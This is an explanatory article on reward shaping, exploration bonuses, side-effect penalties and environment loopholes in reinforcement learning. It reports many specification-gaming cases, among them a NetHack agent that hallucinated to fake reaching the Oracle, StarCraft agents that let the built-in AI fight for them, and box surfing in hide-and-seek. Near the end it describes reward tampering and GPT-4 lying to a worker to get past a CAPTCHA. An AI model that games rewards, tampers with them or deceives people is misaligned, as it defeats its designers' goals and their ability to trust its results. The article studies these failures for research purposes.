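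Time limits cause the same trouble. Researchers commonly train agents in episodes of fixed length, and an agent can be in any state when an episode ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that the potential of that last state can alter the optimal policy. The paper's method deliberately allows this so that shaping has a stronger effect on learning speed, and the rest of the procedure is meant to recover an optimal policy. For language models, Yang and colleagues note that the discount factor is usually 1, so discounting does not shrink a leftover potential. A designer who shapes rewards for partial answers would have to set the potential to 0 at the end of every response, including those that stop at the maximum length.

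Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, any other form of added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes something about the environment. Other forms can still be useful, though Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes take the theorem to mean that only potential-based rewards are. A bonus of 0.5 for entering B, for example, is not potential-based, but a designer who knows the corridor can tell that it does no harm there at this discount factor.

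### Points the agent never has to give back

Many designers reward the agent for being in a good state instead of using potential-based shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes the difference for robots that track a target. Direct shaping gives the agent the current value of Φ as a reward at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards improvement in Φ. Popov and colleagues used direct shaping for grasping, which is why some of their agents held on to the brick and never stacked it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives a football example, in which an agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it, step away and touch it again.

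According to *AI Finds A Way*, stories about this sort of behaviour mostly circulate informally among researchers, so the details are often thin, as they are for two cases from video games. In the first, agents playing StarCraft earned rewards for damaging enemy units. Some units have shields that recharge, and the agents let them do so in order to damage them again. As with the bicycle that went in circles, the agents gained when a shield went down and lost nothing when it came back up. A potential equal to minus the enemy's remaining shields and health would remove the incentive, since each recharge would take away what the agents had earned by draining the shield.

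The other case is from NetHack, a game in which the player descends through a dungeon. Agents trained to raise their score stayed on the early levels and collected points there. If the designer wanted a high score, the agents did what the designer wanted. This counts as a failure of shaping only if the aim was to get deep into the dungeon, because the score was then a reward for intermediate steps.

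Without discounting, a reward for each increase in the score is a difference of potentials, with Φ equal to the score so far. The rewards telescope, so their total is the final score. The agent keeps those points when the game ends, so the reward fails the condition on endings. If the terminal potential were set to 0, the agent would lose all its points at the end, and any reward the designer gives for depth would then decide which policy is best. The boat in CoastRunners, which circled to hit the same targets, also kept its points.

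### What the theorem leaves open

Shaping with potentials preserves the task that the main reward defines, including any mistakes in it. If the reward for stacked bricks had been wrong, adding a potential would not have corrected it.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn faster. In the corridor, the potentials 0, 1, 1, 0 reward the agent for moving to B but penalize the next correct step, to C, by 0.1. Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if each state's potential is its *optimal value*, the best return available from that state. In the corridor, those values are 4.05 for A, 4.5 for B, 5 for C and 0 for Goal. Every correct move then earns a total reward of 0 and every wrong move earns a negative one (−0.855 from B back to A, −0.95 from C back to B), so an agent that considers only its next reward would walk straight to Goal.

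The catch is that a designer who has the optimal values has already solved the task. Ng, Harada and Russell made do with estimates. One of their tests, as Klassen describes it, was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where each step costs 1. An attempted move works with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order on the way, and their potential was

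Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals already completed and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Neither formula requires solving the grid first, and the paper reports that potentials of these kinds can substantially reduce learning time.

A bad estimate does the opposite. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a result that makes it clear why. Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, which are running estimates of the return from each action in each state. Training with a potential produces the same updates as training without one and filling in the table with the potentials at the start. A potential is therefore a first guess at the answer, and an agent with a poor guess has to unlearn it. (The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within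 a state, as most simple ones do.)

Modern agents use neural networks instead of tables, and the theory fits them less well. Adding the same number to all the non-terminal potentials should make no difference, because it changes every return by the same constant. But according to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that such a shift measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning. The few results on learning speed that Bahrpeyma reviews are partial. One, by Laud and DeJong, explains the benefit of shaping through the *reward horizon*, which measures how many more choices an agent has to make after an action before it gets a reward that tells it something useful. If shaping keeps this delay short, the time needed to learn depends on how large one critical part of the task is, not on the size of the whole task.

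Some methods revise the potential during training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to supply one. The telescoping sum survives a revision as long as the potential added when the agent enters a state is also the one subtracted when it leaves. Programs that store old experiences and score them again later can break this condition. Bahrpeyma points out that the terms no longer cancel if the program updates the potential for the arrival but keeps the old one for the departure. When the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, Bahrpeyma also cautions against claiming that the original task's optimal policies are preserved, because the proof then applies to a larger process that includes the agent. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* does prove convergence for agents that store their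 estimates in tables.

The theorem compares the returns of policies but does not predict which policy a particular agent will learn, and this is its most important gap for judging whether an agent will do what its designer meant. Flipping the Lego brick was probably never optimal. A potential based on the height of the same bottom face would still have rewarded the arm once for flipping the brick, and an agent that explored too little could still have got stuck there. A simple precaution is to track the main reward separately during training, because the total can rise even when the agent has stopped making progress on the task itself.

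### When the best reward is not the designer's own

So far a shaping reward that changes the optimal policy has counted as a mistake. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, and later Jonathan Sorg in a 2011 thesis called *The Optimal Reward Problem*, took a different view. They separate the designer's objective from the reward that the agent receives, a distinction Bowling and colleagues also draw on, and ask which reward serves the objective best for a given agent. In symbols, the designer looks for the reward R that maximises

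E[J(π_R)]

where π_R is the policy the agent actually learns from R, and J(π_R) is how well that policy does by the designer's own objective. If the agent always finds an optimal policy, the designer cannot do better than to hand over the objective itself. If the agent has limited abilities, a different reward may do better.

In the corridor, too, whether bonuses for intermediate steps are an error depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the only reward is at Goal, an agent that looks one step ahead sees no difference between its moves at A or B, so it wanders. With added bonuses of 1 for entering B and 2 for entering C, it goes to B, then to C, then to Goal for 5, as the designer wanted. A far-sighted agent with the same rewards would never finish, because shuttling between B and C would return 14.74, compared with 6.85 for walking to Goal.

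The designer didn't need to break the rule here, because using the optimal values as the potential would have guided the short-sighted agent just as well. This assumes, however, that the designer can work out those values. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) starts with a teacher who already has the optimal policy and its values, then develops a method in which the teacher adjusts the rewards to the learner's current policy. In a third method, there is no teacher, and the agent designs its own reward signals as it learns.

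But some limitations remain whatever potential the designer chooses. Suppose a robot plans perfectly using a faulty map. A delivery is worth 10 to the robot's designer, and γ is 0.9. The robot can take a ledge, which needs two moves, or a longer route, which needs four. Its map omits the risk of slipping, so it values the ledge at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the longer route at 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and takes the ledge. In reality it falls off half the time and delivers nothing, so the ledge is worth only 4.5.

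Potential-based rewards cannot change which route this robot chooses. The theorem holds for any probabilities of moving between states, including the wrong ones on the map, so both routes lose the same Φ(s₀) and the ledge still has the higher apparent value. A plain penalty of 2 for stepping onto the ledge lowers its apparent value to 7, and the robot takes the longer route. This raises the designer's real return from 4.5 to 7.29, even though the penalty misstates the designer's goal, which doesn't include avoiding ledges.

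This is a good argument for judging a reward by the behaviour it produces in a particular agent, but a reward chosen this way lacks the protection that potentials offer. Like the rewards that Booth and colleagues' experts overfitted, the ledge penalty suits only one situation. If someone adds a railing so that the robot no longer slips, the robot will still take the long way round because of the penalty, for a return of 7.29 instead of 9.

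## What do novelty bonuses, auxiliary tasks and side-effect penalties change?

Shaping rewards guide an agent towards a goal that the main reward already sets. Designers also add signals for other purposes. A *novelty bonus* rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, which makes exploring a second task for as long as the bonus lasts. An *auxiliary task* gives the agent's neural network something extra to learn, such as predicting what will happen next, and usually doesn't change what the agent is rewarded for. A *side-effect penalty* reduces the agent's reward when it causes damage that the main reward doesn't account for, which deliberately and permanently changes the task.

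### Paying for novelty

The simplest novelty bonus counts visits:

reward = task reward + β/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β and the hundredth earns β/10. Because it shrinks, this bonus is safer than the fixed one in the corridor, where a reward of 1 for every entry into B made shuttling better than finishing. If the bonus for entering B were 1/√N, the second entry would earn only 0.71, too little to make shuttling worthwhile at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, shuttling could stay worthwhile for about a hundred entries.

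Counting works badly when the agent sees images, because it rarely sees exactly the same one twice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used prediction errors instead. Their agent has a model that predicts the result of each action, and the bonus is the size of the model's mistake:

bonus = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where xₜ is the image at time t, aₜ is the action, φ condenses an image into a short list of features, and f is the model's prediction of the next list. As the model learns, familiar places become predictable and their bonus falls.

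In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end, agents without a novelty bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone, and with one type of feature these agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of 48 Atari games. They suggest that this is because people design games so that new sights come with progress. In a few games, including Ice Hockey, these agents did worse than a random one. How far a novelty bonus pulls an agent away from the designer's task therefore depends on the environment.

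### Flowers and televisions

In *AI Finds A Way*, Whidden describes training an agent to explore the world of the video game Pokémon Red. The program stored shrunken screenshots and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none was close enough, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen. The agent soon left the starting room, but once outdoors it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and villagers walked about. Three villagers who can each stand on any of 20 squares produce thousands of different screens, so collecting rewards there was much easier than walking to the next town. Whidden then required a screen to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The animations stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

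Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing random pictures and never stops watching. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. It arises because some things never become predictable. Suppose the bonus is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the average bonus equals the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of its randomness. If a television switches to one of 100 equally likely channels, an agent with a perfect model still earns −log(1/100) ≈ 4.6 for every switch, however long it watches.

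If that television is on square A of the corridor and the bonus is multiplied by β, changing channels forever returns 4.6β/(1 − 0.9) = 46β at γ = 0.9. Walking to Goal returns 4.05, because the agent has already learned to predict the corridor and earns no bonus there. If β is above about 0.09, the optimal policy is to stay with the television.

According to *AI Finds A Way*, the Pokémon agent got stuck only because it was rewarded for novelty, its environment had random animations, and it observed raw pixels. If the agent had observed only that flowers were present, it would have earned nothing by staying. However, the paper cautions that an agent with higher-level observations might get stuck on a higher-level source of novelty.

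An experiment by Burda and colleagues supports this caution. They put a television in their maze, gave the agent an action that changed the channel, and calculated the bonus from features instead of pixels. The television still slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. One set of features came from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. Such features should leave out anything the agent cannot influence, such as passing clouds, but they still include the television because the agent can change the channel.

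The earliest remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, since random pictures never get easier to predict. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) proposes a model that separates noise from novelty so that only novelty adds to the bonus. The problem still appears in recent tests. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a widely used novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in a room with a noisy television as an agent using a goal-reaching method. The television lowered the first agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the second, so a designer who looked only at success rates could easily miss the distraction.

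### Rewards from a language model

A novelty bonus makes no distinction between a flickering flower and an open door. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tried to supply this distinction by taking the auxiliary reward from a language model. They worked with NetHack, which displays short messages such as "The door opens." They gave pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which one was the better sign of progress. Then they trained a reward model on its answers to about 500,000 pairs. The agent received

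reward = α₁ × r_message/N³ + α₂ × r_task

where r_message is the reward model's score for the current message, N counts how often that message has appeared in the episode, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. Messages in the lower half of the scores earned nothing. The count turned out to be essential. Without it, agents got stuck in endless loops, seeking out objects that they had no action for using.

An agent that learned only from the language model's reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. It also behaved more as people would expect. It killed its own pet in about 33% of games, compared with 99% for the agent trained on the score, which earns points for killing the pet.

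The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The agent received 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing before that, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. With the two rewards combined, the new agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts according to Klissarov and colleagues' 2023 paper, and in 40% according to *AI Finds A Way*. But the researchers found that it almost never went past the first level.

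The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes monsters look like other characters. It then stayed near another monster without attacking it. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster would look like the Oracle. The program that awarded the 50 points checked only what the character next to the agent looked like, so it recorded a success.

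Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to unacceptable behaviour together. This seems too favourable a description of the task reward, because an agent trained on it alone never got far enough to misbehave. The check for the Oracle was faulty from the start, and the language model's reward produced an agent skilled enough to exploit the fault.

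The wording of the instructions to Llama 2 mattered too. When the researchers asked for nearly the same thing in different words, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. They also fixed the check so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent could still solve this version, though less often.

Earlier methods tested in the same environment had not found the loophole, and *AI Finds A Way* concludes that nobody should assume an environment is free of loopholes. The Oracle task also shows that failing to find a loophole can be weak evidence that none exists, because a loophole in a test of success becomes visible only when an agent passes the test, and earlier agents had hardly ever done so. To get useful evidence that an environment is safe, a designer needs to test it with agents at least as capable as the ones that will train there, and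 to watch how they succeed as well as how often.

### Tasks that train the network

Jaderberg and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, used extra tasks to improve what the agent's network learns. An agent that plays from images has to turn thousands of pixel values into a useful internal description, or *representation*, and an occasional reward gives it little to learn from. So they added prediction tasks, such as predicting the next reward from recent images, and control tasks, such as learning how to change one part of the picture as much as possible. Each task has its own output, but all of them share the layers of the network that process the images. Training lowers a combined *loss*, a measure of error:

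L = L_main + λ₁L_prediction + λ₂L_control

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the extra tasks. An agent that has not yet found any reward can still learn from the control task. To learn how its movements change the picture, the network has to represent walls, doors and objects, and these features are then available when the first reward arrives.

The rewarded task stays the same as long as the agent chooses its actions with the main output and the scores on the extra tasks never enter its return. Every policy then has the same return as before, so the optimal policies are the same. The extra tasks can still affect which policy the agent learns. If the agent's world contains a noisy television, a task about changing pixels might use up part of a small network's capacity on television pictures, and the agent might play worse. But it would have no incentive to stay by the television unless the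 designer added the pixel changes to the reward.

*rQdia* (2025) adds a loss that penalises changes in the agent's Q-values, its estimates of return, when a program slightly alters the image, for example by shifting it. The paper reports faster learning and higher final rewards on simulated control tasks and Atari games. The loss pushes the agent towards correct estimates when the alteration doesn't matter to the task, because the correct Q-values are then the same for both images. It would favour wrong estimates if the alteration did matter, for example if an object's exact position on the screen showed whether a robot was about to hit a wall.

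Some auxiliary tasks change what the agent is rewarded for. Roy includes auxiliary tasks among the ways to build a reward from several components, and proposes some that add to the reward signal of agents that have to coordinate. Burda and colleagues trained a network to recognise actions as an auxiliary task. The features it produced determined the novelty bonus, so the task affected the reward indirectly.

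### Charging for side effects

Someone who asks a robot to cross a room will probably not think to add that it should leave the vase on the floor in one piece. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a general penalty for damage, so that designers would not have to list every possible kind. They subtract a term from the task reward:

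reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The *baseline* is a state for comparison, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had just done nothing, and d measures how far the current state deviates from it. For d, they proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many possibilities the agent has closed off:

d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

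S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is the highest probability of ever reaching s from x.

Suppose a robot starts at A and earns a reward of 5 for reaching B, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It can reach B in two moves through M, where it would break a vase, or in three moves through C and D. Without a side-effect penalty, the route through M has a return of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the detour has a return of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so the optimal policy is to go through M and break the vase.

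This small world has nine states. In four of them the vase is whole and the robot is at A, B, C or D, and in the other five the vase is broken and the robot is on any of the five squares. The robot can reach all nine states while the vase is whole (ignoring the end of the episode), but only five once it is broken. Entering M therefore adds a penalty of β × 4/9, or about 0.44β, while the detour adds none. If β is above about 1, the robot takes the detour.

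The robot should still be able to break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. If breaking them makes the same share of states unreachable and the omelette earns a return of 4.5, the robot will make it as long as β is below about 10.

In this case the added term expresses something the designer wants but the main reward leaves out. Potential-based shaping could not do this, because breaking the vase would still be optimal.

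*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), developed by Turner and colleagues, replaces the ability to reach states with the ability to earn other rewards. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the agent does not actually receive. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

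where R is the main reward, a₀ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. Dividing by the second sum, which is one common choice of scale, keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the robot has a single auxiliary reward, which is 2 for every step on which the vase is whole and 1 for every step on which it is broken. Standing still at A would return 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and walking into M would return 10, so the penalty for entering M is λ × 10/20 = 0.5λ. The robot takes the detour if λ is above 0.9. This auxiliary reward depends on the vase, so it doesn't help if the designer never thought of the vase. AUP is based on the idea that an action with large effects on many varied auxiliary rewards probably also has a large effect on what the designer cares about.

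Relative reachability penalizes only lost possibilities, whereas AUP penalizes any change in what the agent could achieve, including an increase. AUP could therefore penalize an agent for acquiring a master key on the way to B, but relative reachability would not.

### Where the penalties fail

A badly chosen baseline can create new bad incentives. If a side-effect penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes unrelated to its task. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the customer ate the sushi, the starting state could no longer be reached, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

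Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent had never acted solves this problem but causes another. In a second example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

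Their preferred baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each action and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. This baseline misses delayed damage, because when an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet. The researchers therefore also compare how the situations with and without the action would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. In their small grid worlds, both relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure avoided the bad incentives they tested for when combined with this baseline. They do not claim to have solved the problem, since there may be bad incentives they did not consider.

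These penalties are harder to use outside a small grid. Overman and Bayati note that the original AUP requires the optimal Q-values for every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to choose λ, and does not guarantee how often the agent will cause harm. Their method replaces the Q-values with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller language models, and adjusts the penalty's strength according to how often harm occurs.

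Another limitation is that AUP and a related method that considers future tasks protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. They can therefore miss effects that matter to a person but don't change what the agent can do. If a cleaning robot locks a cupboard containing its owner's medicine, AUP doesn't penalize the robot as long as it never needs to open the cupboard and its auxiliary rewards have nothing to do with the contents.

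## What happens when the environment allows what the designer never thought to forbid?

A side-effect penalty is meant to cover damage that the designer did not think to list. Designers leave similar gaps in the training environment, which enforces only the rules programmed into it. *AI Finds A Way* points out that designers tend to assume an agent will approach a task roughly as a person would. Many of a game's rules can stay unwritten for people, who bring common sense and physical intuition to it, but an agent has only the written rules.

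The reward can be sound in such a case. Suppose a programmer leaves out a wall in the corridor, so that A also connects directly to Goal. Walking through B and C still returns 4.05, but stepping through the gap returns 5, so the optimal policy is to use the gap. An agent that learns this policy in simulation will walk into the wall if it is then used in a real corridor where the wall exists.

Some agents have exploited features close to the task, such as the way a player moves, while others have used features almost unrelated to it, such as the radio waves in a laboratory.

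### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. At each step, the hiders received 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 96 of a game's 240 steps, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The arena contained boxes, ramps and walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. They earned no reward for using objects.

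At first the arena had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* reports that the hiders always won by grabbing a wall and running backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The technology site Packt Hub gives a milder account, in which hiders ran off with a box, and only rarely. In both accounts, the hiders fully met the reward's condition because the seekers could not see them.

The researchers added walls around the arena and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. Baker and colleagues included the outer walls in only some training games, so in the others the penalty was probably all that kept the agents in, although *AI Finds A Way* presumes it was a backup in case agents got past the walls. A single penalty of 10 would have been a weak deterrent, because a team that stayed hidden for all 144 scoring steps would still have had 134 of its 144 points before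 discounting.

After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were pushing ramps up to the shelters and climbing in. Ten million games later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building, which the researchers thought would be the last stage.

After 380 million games in total, however, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the action for moving applied a force to the agent even when it was not standing on the ground, so an agent holding on to the box beneath it moved the box too. A person standing on a crate cannot do this without pushing against something other than the crate.

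The scores were a poor guide to the agents' behaviour, since in a contest they can stay level while both teams improve. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the objects moved, but surfing increased box movement only slightly, so a designer would have had to watch the games to recognise it. The researchers did not remove surfing, and the hiders learned to lock every box before building, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

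The hiders also found that they could force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* describes the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but it evidently did not stop them from pushing ramps through walls.

In a less famous variant of the game, the seekers gained 3 points for each piece of food they collected and the hiders lost 3. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move themselves, to push them into a corner and box them in. No rule prevented other agents from moving the seekers during that phase.

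In this game the hiders received a small penalty for being close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. When the researchers extended the penalty to the whole game, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. They still learned the strategy, but it took about twice as much experience (140 billion steps instead of 70 billion).

### When a fall no longer ends the episode

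A rule that designers add for one reason can also enforce something they never wrote down. In simulated walking tasks, the program usually ends the episode when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This rule, called early termination, saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds and then thrash on the floor, losing points for wasted energy, and the learning algorithm would count those losses against the good steps. Park and colleagues' humanoid did far worse without early termination. But the rule also forbids every way of moving that keeps the torso below the set height.

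Batra and colleagues removed it deliberately. *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes their method, which looks for a varied collection of good policies instead of a single best one. For a simulated humanoid, they sorted the policies by the share of time each foot touched the ground. A share of 1 means the foot never leaves the ground, and they assumed that a share of 0 was impossible.

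*AI Finds A Way* reports that the robot fell over immediately and learned to propel itself with its hips, gliding with its torso and hands in the air. The share of time that each foot touched the ground was close to 0. Because the researchers measured foot contact, the behaviour appeared in a part of the collection that they had expected to stay empty. A measure of forward speed alone would not have revealed it.

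Gliding was a welcome discovery for researchers who wanted variety. A designer who needed the robot to stay upright would have to restore the rule about falling or add that requirement to the reward.

### Practising in a learned copy of Doom

People wrote the physics engine for both hide-and-seek and the humanoid, but *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent in an environment that neural networks had learned from observations of a game. The game was a scenario from the shooter Doom in which the player dodges fireballs from monsters across the room. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

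The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the player acted at random. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller, which chose the actions, then practised entirely inside these predictions.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the monsters from firing at all. Sometimes its movements made a fireball disappear as it began to form, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this partly to the learned model being unreliable in situations unlike those it had learned from, where a controller seeking a high score tends to end up. They also attribute it to the controller's access to the prediction network's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

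To counter this, they made the learned game less predictable. A setting called the *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into each prediction, and a higher temperature makes a particular error harder to exploit reliably. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
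|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with the best practice scores did slightly worse in the real game than a player that acts at random, which survives for 210 steps on average. A designer who chose the temperature by practice score would have chosen the worst controller. At a temperature of 1.30, the learned game was so difficult that the controller learned less from it.

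At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it could get a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge. This was not really an exploit. An environment can therefore fail by leaving out a difficulty as well as by offering a shortcut, and the practice score looks excellent in both cases.

### Letting another program fight

The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recharge were exploiting a shaping reward for damage. In *AI Finds A Way*, Jakob Foerster describes early experiments in the same environment without reward shaping. Each agent controlled one unit, and together they had to defeat an enemy team in a small battle. The rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight.

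When the researchers looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought quite competently. The researchers changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in player could no longer intervene.

The researchers wanted the agents' side to win, and it did. They had also assumed that the agents would do the fighting, but the environment did not enforce this. The feature the agents exploited was in the connection between the training program and the game, not in the battle itself. Leaving the area is also much easier to learn than coordinating several units, so agents would probably find this solution first even if fighting well would eventually have earned as much.

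### A circuit that became a radio

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates candidate designs, scores them and produces variations on the best ones. It has the same weakness as reinforcement learning, because it keeps whatever scores well in the environment where it tests the designs, in this case a real circuit board in a laboratory.

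*AI Finds A Way* describes how researchers used an algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. The algorithm could connect transistors through a grid of switches. The researchers left out capacitors, which normally help set an oscillator's frequency, to force an unusual solution. A circuit earned points for producing any measurable signal, for being close to the target frequency and for keeping its frequency steady.

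One circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It was a radio receiver that used the metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers.

The score was partly to blame, because the program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signal was stable for that long. A longer sample would have exposed this circuit. But if a computer in the room had happened to emit a steady wave at the right frequency, a receiver could have passed a test of any length and failed as soon as somebody switched the computer off. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to change the environment by shielding the board or testing it in another room.

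Inspecting the finished design is not a reliable safeguard either. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell found it hard to understand even the circuits that followed the rules.

### Does the problem exist outside simulators?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is a *failure of abstraction* rather than a programming bug. In their example, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A designer works with a simplified picture of the environment, in which, for instance, moving requires a push against the ground or a circuit generates its own output. The best policy may depend on something this picture leaves out, which the designer may never have thought of.

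On this argument, the same thing can happen in the real world, even without simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic-routing system whose designers assume that the infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, but a sufficiently clever agent might find one.

The simulator cases support this only in part. Exploits that depend on false physics stop working outside the simulator. The Doom controllers trained at low temperatures, for example, died early in the real game. An agent that moves from a faulty simulator to the real world is therefore more likely to perform badly than to cheat successfully. Poor performance is also a problem for the designer, but a few real-world trials would usually reveal it.

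The evolved radio is better evidence because the algorithm tested its circuits on physical hardware. Computers in a laboratory normally emit radio waves, so there was no bug to fix. The designers had just not considered those waves. The StarCraft case also helps, even though it happened inside a game, because the gap was in ordinary software that connected two programs, and such software is common outside games.

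*AI Finds A Way* also describes a safety test in which the language model GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs off a website. A researcher suggested hiring somebody, provided the account and carried out the model's instructions by hand. The model itself came up with the lie it told the worker, that it had a vision impairment, but the test is weak evidence that it would have found this way around the puzzle without help.

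Practice is also slower in the real world. Surfing appeared after 380 million games, which would take more than 700 years in a single physical arena at one minute a game. This slowness offers some protection against rare exploits in robots that learn by doing, but much less in agents that work with software, where an attempt can take a fraction of a second.

In the real world, an agent may also be able to change the task specification itself, by influencing people's preferences or the computer that stores its reward. This is called *reward tampering*. The traffic system, for example, could increase its reward by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume an agent cannot affect the task specification, which is true in a sealed simulator but not outside one.

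### What stricter rules would cost

One way to prevent unplanned behavior is to remove the freedom that allows it. In hide-and-seek, this would also have prevented the forts and the use of ramps, which relied on the same ability as surfing: the agents could push themselves around and grab objects. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the forts, and none of the first four strategies surprised them. They had hoped to see this kind of tool use, and the agents learned it without any reward for building. When the researchers left the walls out of the arena, only four of the six stages appeared. When they also limited each team to one agent, only two appeared, and the hiders mostly ran away with boxes as shields.

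According to a research summary reproduced in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, the evolved radio was only the second known physical device whose sensors arose by a process like evolution. By the same account, this was possible only because the researchers had not fixed what each component was for and had tested the circuits in a real environment. Shielding the board would have prevented the cheating, but it would also have prevented the discovery.

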